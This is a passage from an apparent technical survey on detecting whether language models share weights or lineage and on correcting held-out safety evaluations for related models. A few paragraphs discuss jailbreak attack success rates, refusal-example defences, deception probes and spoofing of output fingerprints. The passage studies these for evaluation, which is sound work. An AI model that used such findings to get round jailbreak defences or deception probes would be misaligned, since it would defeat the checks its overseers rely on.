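FuseLLM-7B is another exception. Its weights are very close to those of Llama 2 7B, but its developers also trained it to reproduce the output probabilities of OpenLLaMA and MPT. AttnDiff gave it similarity scores of about 0.80 with OpenLLaMA and 0.79 with MPT, while a direct comparison of weights gave 0.02 and 0. Zhang and colleagues count this as a success because they aim to find every model that a developer drew on. Someone checking for shared weights would have to count both matches as false alarms, but might still want to know about the connection if their safety result depends on behaviour that distillation can pass on.

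### Models with added layers

SOLAR-10.7B, which Upstage made by duplicating layers of Mistral 7B, is the usual test case for models with added layers.

Liu and colleagues designed their Functional Network Fingerprint for models whose weights were merged, resized or rearranged. They borrow a technique from brain imaging called independent component analysis, which separates a mixture of signals into sources that vary independently. They run ten Wikipedia passages through each model, identify 64 groups of units that tend to be active together, and record each group's average activity at each token. They then calculate the Spearman correlation between every group in one model and every group in the other, average it over the passages, and report the highest of the 4,096 results. They treat a correlation above 0.5 as strong.

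SOLAR-10.7B scored 0.574 against Mistral 7B, while ordinary CKA gave 0.32 for the same pair. A community model that also adds layers to Mistral 7B scored 0.582. Unrelated models from different developers scored at most 0.38.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.575 against a Qwen1.5 model of the same size, and 0.537 against the 3B version of Qwen2.5. Liu and colleagues regard these results as correct because they want to recognise a model's family. A held-out test often has to establish something narrower, which is whether two models share weights. On this evidence, a score of 0.57 could mean that they do, or only that one developer trained both in a similar way.

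The layer-by-layer robust test may work better on a model like SOLAR. It would compare each of SOLAR's 48 layers with each of Mistral's 32, making 1,536 pairs, and a Mistral layer that was duplicated should match more than one SOLAR layer. Zhu and colleagues don't report a result for SOLAR, but they did locate the layers in several models that had been made shallower.

### Estimating the parents of a merge

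Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA to make such checks quick. The program downloads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model, instead of about 15 gigabytes, and takes around two minutes without a graphics processor. It reads about half a million weights of each matrix type in a layer, always from the same positions in matrices of the same size, so it can compare any two models directly. It then combines four kinds of evidence: layer-by-layer variation in the weights, LayerNorm multipliers and biases, direct cosine similarity, and singular values.

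Because every model's sample comes from the same positions, the arithmetic of a merge also applies to the samples. If $x_0$ is the base's sample, $x_i$ the sample of parent $i$, and $y$ that of the merge, then

$$y - x_0 \approx \sum_i \beta_i\,(x_i - x_0)$$

and ordinary least squares gives the shares $\beta_i$. Subtracting the base is essential. The parents are fine-tunes of one model, so their raw weights are nearly identical and a regression on them would produce noise. The changes that each fine-tune made are usually quite different.

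In the earlier toy merge, the two fine-tunes had moved from the base by (+0.02, −0.01) and (−0.01, +0.03), and the merge had moved by (+0.005, +0.010). The shares of the two fine-tunes in the merge, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, must therefore satisfy $0.02\beta_1 - 0.01\beta_2 = 0.005$ and $-0.01\beta_1 + 0.03\beta_2 = 0.010$. The only solution is one half each.

For Monarch-7B, the estimates were 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, against published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. For NeuralPipe-7B, a merge whose proportions change from layer to layer, the estimates for the attention matrices had a correlation of 0.999 with the published curve.

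Good estimates of the parents' shares don't prove that a model is a merge, because adding a second candidate parent always improves the fit a little. Even for a sibling fine-tune that is not a merge, two parents can leave about 25% less error than one. The program calls a model a merge only if the mixture removes at least 30% of the error that the best single parent leaves. Monarch reached 22%, so the program labelled it ambiguous even though the estimated shares were right.

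The user also has to supply the candidate parents. AlphaMonarch-7B is a fine-tune of Monarch, and when Bin Adil and Aamir left Monarch off the list, the fit assigned a share of 0.44 to one of its grandparents. The shares then describe distant ancestry rather than how the model was made. This often matters little for splitting a test set, since Monarch derives from Mistral 7B whatever the proportions.

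modelDNA first decides whether two models are related by using a logistic model to turn the four kinds of evidence into a probability. It reports a relationship at 0.90 or above and calls anything from 0.50 to 0.90 unresolved. If it can't calculate one kind of evidence, it fills in the average for unrelated models, so a missing measurement isn't treated as evidence either way.

On real models with documented parents, the program identified all 13 derivatives and raised no false alarms in 107 unrelated pairs. That result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 3%. Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the probabilities on artificial models, and they advise readers to trust the rankings more than the exact values. They left SOLAR-10.7B out of the scoring because the program rules out a match between models with different numbers of layers. It therefore gave "no match" for SOLAR, which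 isn't evidence that SOLAR is independent.

### Two accusations based on weak statistics

In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group calculated the standard deviation of the attention weights in each layer of both models. The two models' values had a correlation of 0.927 across layers, well above the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that the group gave for unrelated models. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, Huawei denied the accusation, the group's analysis disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could rerun it.

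Chen and colleagues later applied the same kind of statistic to 27 pairs of models from different developers. More than half scored above 0.7, and five scored at least 0.927, the score for Pangu and Qwen. Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B reached 0.956. The group's range for unrelated models was therefore much too low, and the score for Pangu and Qwen is unremarkable.

This doesn't clear Huawei. Known derivatives in the same study scored at least 0.997, but most had only ordinary post-training, and a model that a developer had rebuilt and trained for much longer might score lower. Comparing individual units layer by layer would be far more informative, since there is no reason to expect those to match in unrelated models.

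In January 2026, Upstage was accused of making Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air. The accusation had a similar flaw, since it relied only on the 96.8% similarity of the two models' LayerNorm weights. Upstage replied that it had trained the model from scratch, and it publicly showed training logs and intermediate checkpoints. Early checkpoints are good evidence in such cases because a fine-tune of another company's model would start out already trained.

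Some arithmetic shows how little the 96.8% meant. If two long lists of numbers are unrelated but have the same average $m$ and standard deviation $s$, their cosine similarity will be close to

$$\frac{m^2}{m^2+s^2}.$$

This equals 0.968 when $s$ is about 18% of $m$. Two unrelated sets of LayerNorm weights that vary by that much around a shared average would produce the disputed score. Subtracting the average before computing cosine similarity removes the problem. The two short lists from the earlier example have a cosine similarity of 0.95, but their correlation is −1.

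In both disputes, the accusers chose a statistic that describes general properties of trained networks. They would have found this weakness before publication if they had compared it across a few dozen pairs of unrelated models of similar size and design.

### Choosing a test

All these methods need the weights, and several also require running both models. The table gives the results from the tests described above.

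| Method | Access | Cost | Changes it survived | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust test | Weights, and running both models | Matching thousands of units for each pair of layers | Shuffling, rotation, pruning, retrained layers | About as many as the threshold implies on 141 unrelated pairs, without a guarantee |
| HuRef | Weights | Low | Shuffling and light fine-tuning, but not altered LayerNorm weights | No rate at a fixed threshold; highest unrelated score 0.38 |
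| Trace | Weights | Low | Fine-tuning, quantisation, merging, setting up to 30% of weights to zero | None of 37 pairs listed as having separate bases scored as high as a known derivative |
| Gate spectra | Weights | Low | Fine-tuning, quantisation, removal of six layers | 4 of 90 |
| REEF | Weights, and running both models | Low to moderate | Very long fine-tuning | Frequent in some tests; unrelated scores up to 0.91 |
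| AttnDiff | Weights, and attention patterns from both models | 60 pairs of short prompts | Very long fine-tuning, merging | Unrelated families below 0.22, but up to 0.80 after training on another model's outputs |
| modelDNA | A small part of the weight files | About two minutes per model | Fine-tuning, continued pretraining, most quantisation, but not added layers | 0 of 107 |
| FNF | Weights, and running both models | Ten passages of text | Fine-tuning, merging, 50% pruning, added layers | No rate given; models from the same series also pass 0.5 |

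The false-alarm figures aren't directly comparable, because each study chose its own models and thresholds. *Large Language Model Copyright Auditing via Fingerprinting* (2025), a survey of the field, also describes the reliability of fingerprinting as uncertain, citing the lack of a standard evaluation and the many ways developers modify models. The survey provides a benchmark of 149 models, but these come from only a few foundation models, so its results may not carry over to new foundation models.

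Chen and colleagues and He and colleagues also use the word "distillation" loosely. Both test it on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which starts from Qwen's weights. Their high scores therefore show that the fingerprints survive heavy fine-tuning, but provide no evidence about a student model trained from randomly initialized weights.

modelDNA is a reasonable first pass for a held-out set because it is fast enough to run on every candidate. The exact test can then check any pair with the same architecture. If the numbers of layers or units differ, the robust test should cover every pair of layers, with a threshold strict enough for that many comparisons. A high score from REEF, AttnDiff or FNF is a reason to look at the weights more closely, but it is not enough to exclude a model for sharing a base.

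## Testing relatedness from outputs alone

Researchers can't test a model's weights when a company sells access to the model without releasing it. They can only send prompts and read the replies, though some services also return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Tests based on this evidence find many derivatives, but they measure how similarly two models behave, and models can behave similarly without sharing any weights.

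Zhu and colleagues found that behaviour can mislead even an investigator who has the full next-token probabilities. Alongside their weight tests, they calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions of Llama 2 7B and those of other models. If $P$ and $Q$ are two models' probabilities for the next token, and $M$ is the average of the two, then

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}.$$

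The result is 0 if the predictions are identical and increases the more they differ. The table shows it on a log scale, starting with the model closest to Llama 2 7B.

| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Shares weights? | Log of the divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B (the first version) | No | −11.10 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Yes | −10.87 |
| Amber | No | −10.69 |
| CodeLlama 7B | Yes | −10.62 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.1 | No | −10.40 |
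| Orca 2 7B | Yes | −10.34 |
| Llemma 7B | Yes | −10.24 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | No | −8.38 |

Two unrelated models, the first Llama and Amber, are closer to Llama 2 than CodeLlama is. A cut-off loose enough to include all four derivatives would also include three of the four unrelated models. Training on code evidently changed CodeLlama's predictions a lot, while the first Llama and Llama 2 came from the same developer and were probably trained on much of the same text.

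### Agreement with a suspected parent

No fixed similarity threshold works, so an investigator needs to know how similar the suspect's outputs are to those of models it doesn't descend from. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) estimates this with control models, which should have abilities similar to the suspected parent's but clearly not be ancestors of the suspect.

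The investigator sends the same $T$ prompts to every model and records only the most likely next token. The prompts are unfinished sentences of five to twenty words that could continue in several ways, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". Famous quotations are unsuitable because nearly every model would complete them the same way. The agreement $\mu$ between two models is the share of prompts on which they give the same token.

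The next step is to check whether the suspect agrees with its suspected parent significantly more often than with each control. If $\mu$ is its agreement with the suspected parent and $\mu_i$ its agreement with control $i$, the usual test for two proportions calculates

$$z_i = \frac{\mu-\mu_i}{\sqrt{2\,\bar\mu_i(1-\bar\mu_i)/T}}$$

where $\bar\mu_i$ is the average of the two rates. Each $z_i$ gives a p-value, and Holm's method corrects for the number of controls. The investigator reports a relationship only if the suspected parent beats every control.

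Here is an invented example with 1,000 prompts and three controls. The suspect gives the same token as its suspected parent on 520 prompts.

| Control | Prompts with the same token | $z$ | p-value | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480 | 1.79 | 0.037 | 0.050 |
| B | 455 | 2.91 | 0.002 | 0.025 |
| C | 410 | 4.93 | 0.0000004 | 0.017 |

All three p-values are below their thresholds, so the test reports a relationship. At the same rates, the p-value for control A would be 0.10 with 500 prompts, too high for the test to report a relationship, and 0.001 with 3,000 prompts.

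More prompts make it more certain that the four-point gap over control A is real, but they don't show what caused it. The suspected parent could be an unrelated model trained on text similar to that used for the suspect's true base. If the true base wasn't among the controls, the counts could look the same. The p-value therefore accounts only for chance in the selection of prompts, whereas the exact weight test gives a p-value for the hypothesis that the two models are independent.

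The formula also treats the two rates as coming from separate sets of prompts, but every model answers the same prompts. Easy prompts probably raise both rates together, which would make the test somewhat too cautious.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the method on two collections from Hugging Face. One had 10 pretrained models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and 100 derivatives of them. The other had 57 smaller pretrained models and 383 known parent–child pairs. The test had to pick a parent from all the pretrained models, without starting from a suspected one. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the relationships it reported were correct, and it found 89% of the true ones in one collection and 82% in the other. More prompts would add little, since the true parent was the model with the highest agreement in only 93% and 89% of cases.

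Going from 500 to 2,000 prompts on the smaller models raised the share of relationships found from 56% to 77%, but the share of reports that were correct fell from 95% to 92% because the longer test had begun to pick up similarities between models that weren't parent and child. Choosing prompts carefully worked better than adding more. When the researchers drew 64 candidates for each prompt and kept the one that best separated the known models, 500 prompts did about as well as 3,000 ordinary ones.

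The choice of controls matters even more. With four controls picked at random, only 55% of the reported relationships were correct in the first collection, and fewer than 10% in the second, which included specialised models. Two medical models may agree often because both specialise in medicine, and comparing them with general-purpose controls would make that agreement look like descent. A control that descends from the suspected parent can also hide a real relationship, so someone checking a held-out model against Llama 3.1 8B should not use other Llama 3.1 fine-tunes as controls.

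When the investigator already suspected a particular parent, almost no reports were wrong. But the researchers chose the false parents at random, so few resembled the true one. In practice, people usually suspect a particular parent because the two models seem alike.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a harder case in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-1.4B-deduped were trained separately on two versions of one text collection, the Pile, the second with duplicate documents removed. The researchers compared several models with Pythia-1.4B, using the ten pretrained models from the first collection as controls.

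| Model compared with Pythia-1.4B | Fine-tuned from it? | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| pythia-1.4b-sft-full | Yes | 82.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B-deduped | No | 79.8% |
| pythia1.4B-finetuned-on-lamini-docs | Yes | 77.1% |
| Phi-2, the closest control | No | 64.5% |

The separately trained model agreed with Pythia-1.4B more often than one of Pythia-1.4B's fine-tunes did. The test would have reported a relationship with a p-value of about 0.00001.

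Their prompts came from the Pile, which both Pythia models had trained on, and this probably raised the agreement. But the problem also appears with ordinary prompts. Nikolić and colleagues found that the two versions of Pythia-410M agreed on 62% of these, compared with an average of 33% for pairs of pretrained models. Testing the weights of the Pythia pairs would still be worthwhile, given the shared initialisations that Tang and colleagues found.

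### Family trees from a genetic distance

An investigator who has no particular parent in mind can compare every pair of models. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) does this with Nei's genetic distance, which biologists use to compare how common each variant of a gene is in two populations. Here, a model corresponds to a population, a prompt to a gene, and each possible next token to a variant of that gene.

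They cut off lines from mathematical texts or computer programs partway through, and sample each model's next token several times. If $A(t\mid c)$ is the share of model $A$'s samples that gave token $t$ after prompt $c$, the similarity of models $A$ and $B$ is

$$S(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{c,t} A(t\mid c)\,B(t\mid c)}{\sqrt{\sum_{c,t} A(t\mid c)^2\;\sum_{c,t} B(t\mid c)^2}}$$

and the distance is $-\ln S$. Suppose there is a single prompt, after which one model writes "the" three times out of four and "a" once, while the other writes each of them half the time. The similarity is $0.5/\sqrt{0.625 \times 0.5}$, or about 0.89, and the distance is about 0.11.

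Different models often split the same word into different tokens, so the researchers compare the first four characters of each reply instead of the first token. They found that 128 prompts with 32 samples each, or 4,096 short queries per model, gave a good balance between precision and the number of queries. Neighbour joining, a standard algorithm, then turns the distances between models into a tree.

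Yax and colleagues applied this to 111 open models and 45 closed ones. For five derivatives of Mistral 7B whose history is public, the inferred tree matched the real one. Among the open models, the method separated the Llama models by version and size, and put Qwen, Mistral and Bloom in clear groups. But it mixed up Pythia, OPT, Falcon and some GPT-3 models. The researchers note that OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were all trained on versions of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. Neighbouring branches can therefore reflect shared data as well as shared weights.

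The tree doesn't show which model came first either. Biologists usually place extinct ancestors at the forks and living species at the tips. With language models, the ancestor is often one of the models being compared, and the algorithm puts it at a tip next to its descendants.

Chat services also make testing harder because they add their own text around the user's prompt. Only 14 of the 45 closed models could continue a piece of text exactly as given, so the researchers analysed the others separately. Anyone using Cursor's product to confirm that Composer 2 descends from Kimi K2.5 would have the same problem, because they would be comparing Kimi with Composer plus whatever instructions Cursor adds.

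*Stemma* (2026) includes those additions in its definition of the suspect, which is a model together with its deployment settings. It counts two suspects as related if their underlying models are related. Its method needs the source model's raw next-token scores but only text from the suspect. This suits many held-out tests, in which the team runs the development model on its own computers and reaches the held-out model through a company's interface.

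### Comparing the meaning of whole answers

A single token is a small part of what a model does. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, use complete answers to 600 prompts, 100 from each of six standard question sets. A separate model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so "holiday" and "vacation" come out close together. The researchers join a model's 600 embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_{600}$ into one very long list and shrink it with a matrix $R$ of random numbers:

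$$\tau = R\,[e_1, e_2, \dots, e_{600}].$$

They call the shorter list $\tau$ the model's DNA. Random projection of this kind roughly preserves distances, so models with similar answers get similar lists. Every model uses the same $R$, and adding a new model doesn't require recalculating the lists for the old ones.

To test it, Wu and colleagues collected 305 models from 153 organisations. They took 83 related pairs from Hugging Face's records and drew another 83 pairs at random, which they treated as unrelated. They trained a classifier on 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. The classifier was right 92% to 93% of the time, depending on the embedding model, compared with 74% for a classifier based on PhyloLM distances. Assuming that two models are related if they come from the same organisation was right 59% of the time and caught only a third of the documented relationships.

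These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy. Most of the random pairs were easy. The scores of the same-organisation rule imply that only about one in eight of them came from a single organisation, so the test contained few pairs like the two Pythia models. Each test set also had only about 33 pairs, so one mistake changes the accuracy by three points. Because Hugging Face's records are incomplete, a few of the "unrelated" pairs may have been related.

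Half of the pairs in the test were related, which is unlikely in a real held-out set. The reported scores imply that the classifier wrongly matched about 11% of the unrelated pairs. Suppose a team checks ten held-out models against five development models, and five of the 50 pairs are related. The classifier would find nearly all five, but it would also wrongly match about five of the 45 unrelated pairs, so about half of its matches would be wrong.

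In a further experiment, prompts made of random words worked at least as well as real questions, with 95% accuracy, so a tester doesn't need prompts on any particular subject. Another experiment showed that the distance was a poor measure of how much training separates two models. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B Instruct on ten mathematics examples moved it 0.69 from the original, while 10,000 examples moved it only 0.80.

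### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem of similar behaviour by using the order of the text in a developer's training run, which separately trained models don't share. Language models memorise later training text slightly better than earlier text. A fine-tune inherits this pattern from its base, while a model trained separately on the same text in a different order has a different pattern.

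The investigator takes many passages from the base's training data and finds how probable the suspect rates each one. Some passages are easier to predict than others, so it helps to divide by the probability from a reference model known to be unrelated. If $B(x_i)$ is the suspect's probability for passage $x_i$, $R(x_i)$ is the reference model's, and $t_i$ is the passage's position in training, the result is the Spearman correlation

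$$\rho\left(\ln\frac{B(x_i)}{R(x_i)},\; t_i\right).$$

A positive correlation means that the suspect model assigns higher probability to text from late in the base model's training. Developers normally shuffle their data, so a model unrelated to that training run can show such a correlation only by chance. The p-values are therefore exact, as in the weight test of Zhu and colleagues, however much the training data overlap.

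The correlations are small, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. With a million passages, a correlation of 0.01 gives a p-value below $10^{-22}$. Using a reference model cuts the text required by about a factor of ten.

The researchers tested 29 derivatives of Pythia and 12 of OLMo. The p-value was at most $10^{-8}$ for all but four of the Pythia models, and below $10^{-4}$ for every OLMo model. The four exceptions were small, and three had become much worse than their base at predicting ordinary text. Unrelated models such as Llama 3 8B gave p-values above 0.1. The test also distinguished Pythia-6.9B from Pythia-6.9B-deduped, the kind of pair on which the agreement test failed.

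The test also exposed an error in the documentation of Pythia-2.8B-deduped, a model researchers often use to study training. The model matched the order of the original data with a p-value of $10^{-60}$, so it was apparently not trained on the deduplicated data that its documentation names.

The test also works with an interface that returns only text, although less efficiently. The researchers sampled one token for each of three million passages and got a p-value of 0.00016 for OLMo 7B. They estimate that a typical test would cost about $179 at the May 2025 prices of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model.

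The main obstacle is that someone must have the base model's training data in its original order. Pythia's and OLMo's developers have released this data, but many others keep theirs private because of copyright or competition. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of one harmless part, such as the Wikipedia articles. A team planning a safety experiment could also choose OLMo as a development model, which would give the team a reliable way to check whether a closed held-out model descends from the same base.

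A low p-value shows that the suspect depends in some way on the base's training run, usually because it inherited the weights. In principle, a student distilled from the base also depends on that run, because it learned from the base's outputs. The guarantee covers only models with no connection to the base, so a distilled student could also get a low p-value.

### Why separately trained models make the same mistakes

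Two models with separate weights can behave alike because one learned from the other's outputs, or because both learned from the same text. The first cause, distillation, is harder to allow for because it is designed to copy behaviour. Wu and colleagues list distillation among the relationships they want to trace, so a match between teacher and student would be a correct result for LLM DNA, but it would be a false positive in a test for shared weights.

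Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how far similar mistakes extend across developers. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer. This measure excludes questions both got right because two good models agree on most questions for that reason alone.

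On the Hugging Face leaderboard, pairs of models picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On Stanford's leaderboard, the figures were 60% and 33%. Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, so part of the agreement above chance comes from the questions rather than from anything the models share.

The researchers then estimated what made some pairs of models agree more than others. Sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to agreement on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 on Stanford's. Sharing an architecture added 7.6 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard. The architecture effect may partly reflect shared weights, since fine-tunes usually keep their base model's architecture, but the researchers did not sort the models by lineage.

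On Stanford's leaderboard, accuracy had a larger effect than the developer on how many wrong answers two models shared. Kim and colleagues estimate that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average share about 13.5 percentage points more of their wrong answers than two average models do. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the difference is 5 points. According to Kim and colleagues, *Great Models Think Alike* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that accounts for the probabilities models give to each answer.

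The leading models from several companies, an obvious choice for a held-out set, may share more mistakes than a set of weaker models would, even if their weights are all independent.

Very high agreement can also suggest that two models are related. Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B picked the same wrong answer 97% of the time, which makes sense because Meta built the vision model on the text model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 agreed 99.87% of the time, but Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting them. The average for all pairs was 60%, so this is a good reason to ask the two companies whether the models are related, though it doesn't prove that they share weights.

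Shared mistakes can also distort the scoring of a test. When Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge, marking other models' answers against its own, the results overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because wrong answers that matched the judge's counted as correct. The bias tended to be larger for models from the judge's own developer. A held-out model can therefore score too high if the judge behaves like it.

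### Behaviour and developer as guides to transfer

In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (May 2026) compared measured behaviour and the developer's name as predictors of whether a safety result will transfer. They collected answers from 79 models from at least 20 companies to 2,622 prompts, most of them attempts to get harmful help. They turned the answers into embeddings, much as in LLM DNA, and used these to place models with similar answers close together on a map.

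The researchers tested a defence that placed a single example of a harmful request and a good refusal before the user's prompt. For each of 23 development models, they found which of 220 such examples most reduced successful attacks, then tried that example on other models. For each of these target models, they compared several ways of choosing which development model's defence to use.

Borrowing from the development model with the most similar behaviour worked best. It reduced the success rate of attacks by about 2 percentage points more than borrowing from a model by the same company (p = 0.03). Choosing by company was not significantly better than choosing a development model at random. Of 44 targets, choosing by behaviour gave the better defence for 18, typically by 7.5%, and choosing by company gave the better defence for 15, typically by only 1.4%.

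The advantage is real but small, partly because the defences differed little in value. A single refusal example was the best choice for about 40% of the target models, so for many of them it hardly mattered which development model the team borrowed from. The comparison also covers only this kind of defence, and the team used a simple search for refusal phrases to judge whether each attack had succeeded.

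The study compared behaviour with the company's name, not with lineage, so its result is a good argument against grouping held-out models by developer. It doesn't show that behaviour is a better guide than a shared base.

The map shows that models from different lineages can behave alike. Helm and colleagues found three loose clusters. One contained Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, both derived from Llama, together with Qwen3 models and OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini. Many models in this cluster are reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. The researchers limited replies to 512 tokens and counted empty ones as refusals, so some of the similarity may come from reasoning models running out of tokens before they answered.

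The map also predicted well how vulnerable a model would be to attacks. Combined with the model's own results on only five prompts, it gave better predictions than the average for other models from the same company. Harmless prompts worked about as well for this as a typical category of harmful ones. Similarly, PhyloLM distances predicted scores on six ability benchmarks, even for model families that Yax and colleagues had left out when fitting the predictions. The average correlation between predicted and true scores was 0.68. Similarity in behaviour can therefore help predict test results whether or not it reveals a model's base.

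### When look-alikes count as independent

A student model trained from random weights on a development model's outputs may or may not be a fair held-out model, depending on the claim being tested.

The student is a good held-out model for testing whether a deception probe works on new weights, because it didn't inherit the teacher's hidden units. Its similar behaviour also makes a failure easier to interpret. The two models deceive in much the same situations, so if the probe works on the teacher but not on the student, they probably represent deception differently.

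The student is a poor held-out model for testing whether a set of jailbreak prompts works on new models. It learned when to refuse from the teacher, and Angell and colleagues found that distillation passes on weaknesses to jailbreaks. Success on both models would therefore be little more evidence than success on one.

Shared training data is harder to judge, since almost every large model was trained on much of the same web text. This overlap arguably should stay in the test, because the models that a government institute examines next year will also have been trained on that text, and some on one another's outputs. A held-out set without any such overlap would represent models that nobody is likely to build, and it might be impossible to assemble.

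That argument works for a claim about typical future models, but if ten models tend to fail on the same prompts, the effective number of models is still below ten. Such a set also leaves out models with unusual training, such as one trained only on carefully filtered text. To support a claim that covers those models, the held-out set must include at least one of them. Including models trained from separate random starting weights is not enough.

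It makes sense to record shared weights and similar behaviour separately, and to use whichever matters for the claim. A closed model's behaviour is easy to measure, but whether it shares weights with a development model may remain unknown. If its outputs strongly match those of a development model's base, that is a reason to ask the developer whether the two are related. A weak match should leave the entry for shared weights at "unknown", because CodeLlama would have looked unrelated to Llama 2 from its outputs despite being built on it, and because a developer who wants to hide a model's origin can spoof an output fingerprint.

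## Splitting and counting models by lineage

Held-out models that share a base with a development model can bias the average result of a held-out test, and those that share a base with one another can make the average look more certain than it is. A test can have either problem without the other, and the two need different remedies.

### Bias from relatives of the development models

Suppose a team develops a defence against jailbreaks on one model and tests it on ten held-out models. Six of these share the development model's base, and the defence lowers the attack success rate on them by 30 percentage points. The other four have different bases, and the defence lowers the rate on them by only 10 points. The team reports an average of 22 points, but someone who applies the defence to a model with a new base should expect about 10.

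If $f$ is the share of held-out models that are related to a development model, $g_r$ the average gain on those models and $g_u$ the average gain on the unrelated ones, then

$$\text{reported gain} = g_u + f\,(g_r - g_u).$$

In the example, this is 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 22. The number of models does not appear in the formula, so testing 60 related and 40 unrelated models would still give 22. The standard error would be much smaller, which would make the team more confident in the wrong number.

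The bias disappears if the two groups respond alike, as they might for readable jailbreak prompts. It could be large for a probe that depends on where features are represented in a model. The team can find out how large the bias is only by calculating the two averages separately.

### How many models a set is worth

Now suppose that none of the held-out models is related to a development model, but that they come in lineages of $m$ models each. There are $n$ models in total, and each result has variance $s^2$. The correlation between two results is $r$ if the models share a lineage and zero if they don't. The variance of the average adds up $n$ variances and $n(m-1)$ covariances and divides by $n^2$, which gives

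$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{s^2}{n}\,\big(1+(m-1)r\big).$$

Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. They have the same problem when they interview several people from each household. Dividing the number of models by it gives the effective number of models:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

The table applies this to 12 models in three lineages of four, with results that have a standard deviation of 10 points.

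| $r$ | Design effect | Effective number of models | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 12 | 2.9 points |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 7.5 | 3.7 points |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 5.3 points |
| 1 | 4.0 | 3 | 5.8 points |

Adding relatives barely raises the effective number of models when $r$ is high. With 100 models in each of the three lineages and $r = 0.8$, the effective number is 3.74, and it can never exceed 3/0.8, or 3.75. Four lineages of four models each would give 4.7. If a team can test 12 models, six pairs of relatives give an effective number of 6.7 at this value of $r$, compared with 12 for unrelated models.

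Lineages in real sets usually differ in size, so the sum of the squared lineage sizes divided by $n$ replaces $m$. If the 12 models come in lineages of nine, two and one, this is 86/12, or about 7.2, and the effective number at $r = 0.8$ is only 2.0 because the large lineage dominates the average. Averaging within each lineage first, and then across the three lineages, raises the effective number to 3.3. It also fits a claim about new bases better, because each base counts once.

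### Estimating the correlation within lineages

The value of $r$ differs between results, even for the same set of models. It is probably higher for a probe than for a readable prompt, so a value estimated for one shouldn't be used for the other. The team should also estimate $r$ from the quantity it reports. If it reports the improvement from a defence, the relevant correlation is between the models' improvements, not between their scores without the defence.

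The usual estimate compares the variation between lineages with the variation within them. Here are some invented gains for three lineages of four models:

| Lineage | Gains in points | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 23, 26, 27 | 24 | 10.0 |
| B | 15, 17, 18, 22 | 18 | 8.7 |
| C | 9, 11, 13, 15 | 12 | 6.7 |

Let $W$ be the average variance within lineages, here 8.4. Let $B$ be $m$ times the variance of the lineage averages, here 4 × 36 = 144. The estimate is

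$$\hat r = \frac{B-W}{B+(m-1)W} = \frac{144-8.4}{144+3\times 8.4} \approx 0.80.$$

With three lineages, the estimate of $r$ is very rough. If the gains follow normal distributions, the 95% interval for $r$ runs from about 0.33 to 0.99, so the 12 models could provide as much information as three to six independent models. Testing each model on more prompts would make its result more precise but would add no information about how lineages differ.

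A team with few lineages can take $r$ from a larger collection of models tested in a similar way, or report the standard error for both a low and a high value of $r$. The most cautious choice is to assume $r$ is 1 and count lineages instead of models.

### Why the usual corrections fail with few lineages

The 12 gains average 18 points. Treating the models as independent gives a standard error of 1.7 and a 95% interval from 14.3 to 21.7. Using only the three lineage averages gives a standard error of 3.5. With three averages, Student's t-distribution has two degrees of freedom, so the interval extends 4.3 standard errors each way, from 3.1 to 32.9. The interval is this wide because three lineages give only a rough estimate of how much lineages vary.

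Many researchers would use clustered standard errors here. The basic formula sums each lineage's deviations from the overall average (+24, 0 and −24), adds the squares of these sums, takes the square root and divides by 12, which gives 2.8. Multiplying by 1.96, as many programs do, gives an interval from 12.5 to 23.5. Under the same assumption of normal distributions, such intervals from three equal lineages include the true value only 75% of the time. A common correction brings the standard error back to 3.5, but with the multiplier of 1.96 the interval still includes the true value only 81% of the time.

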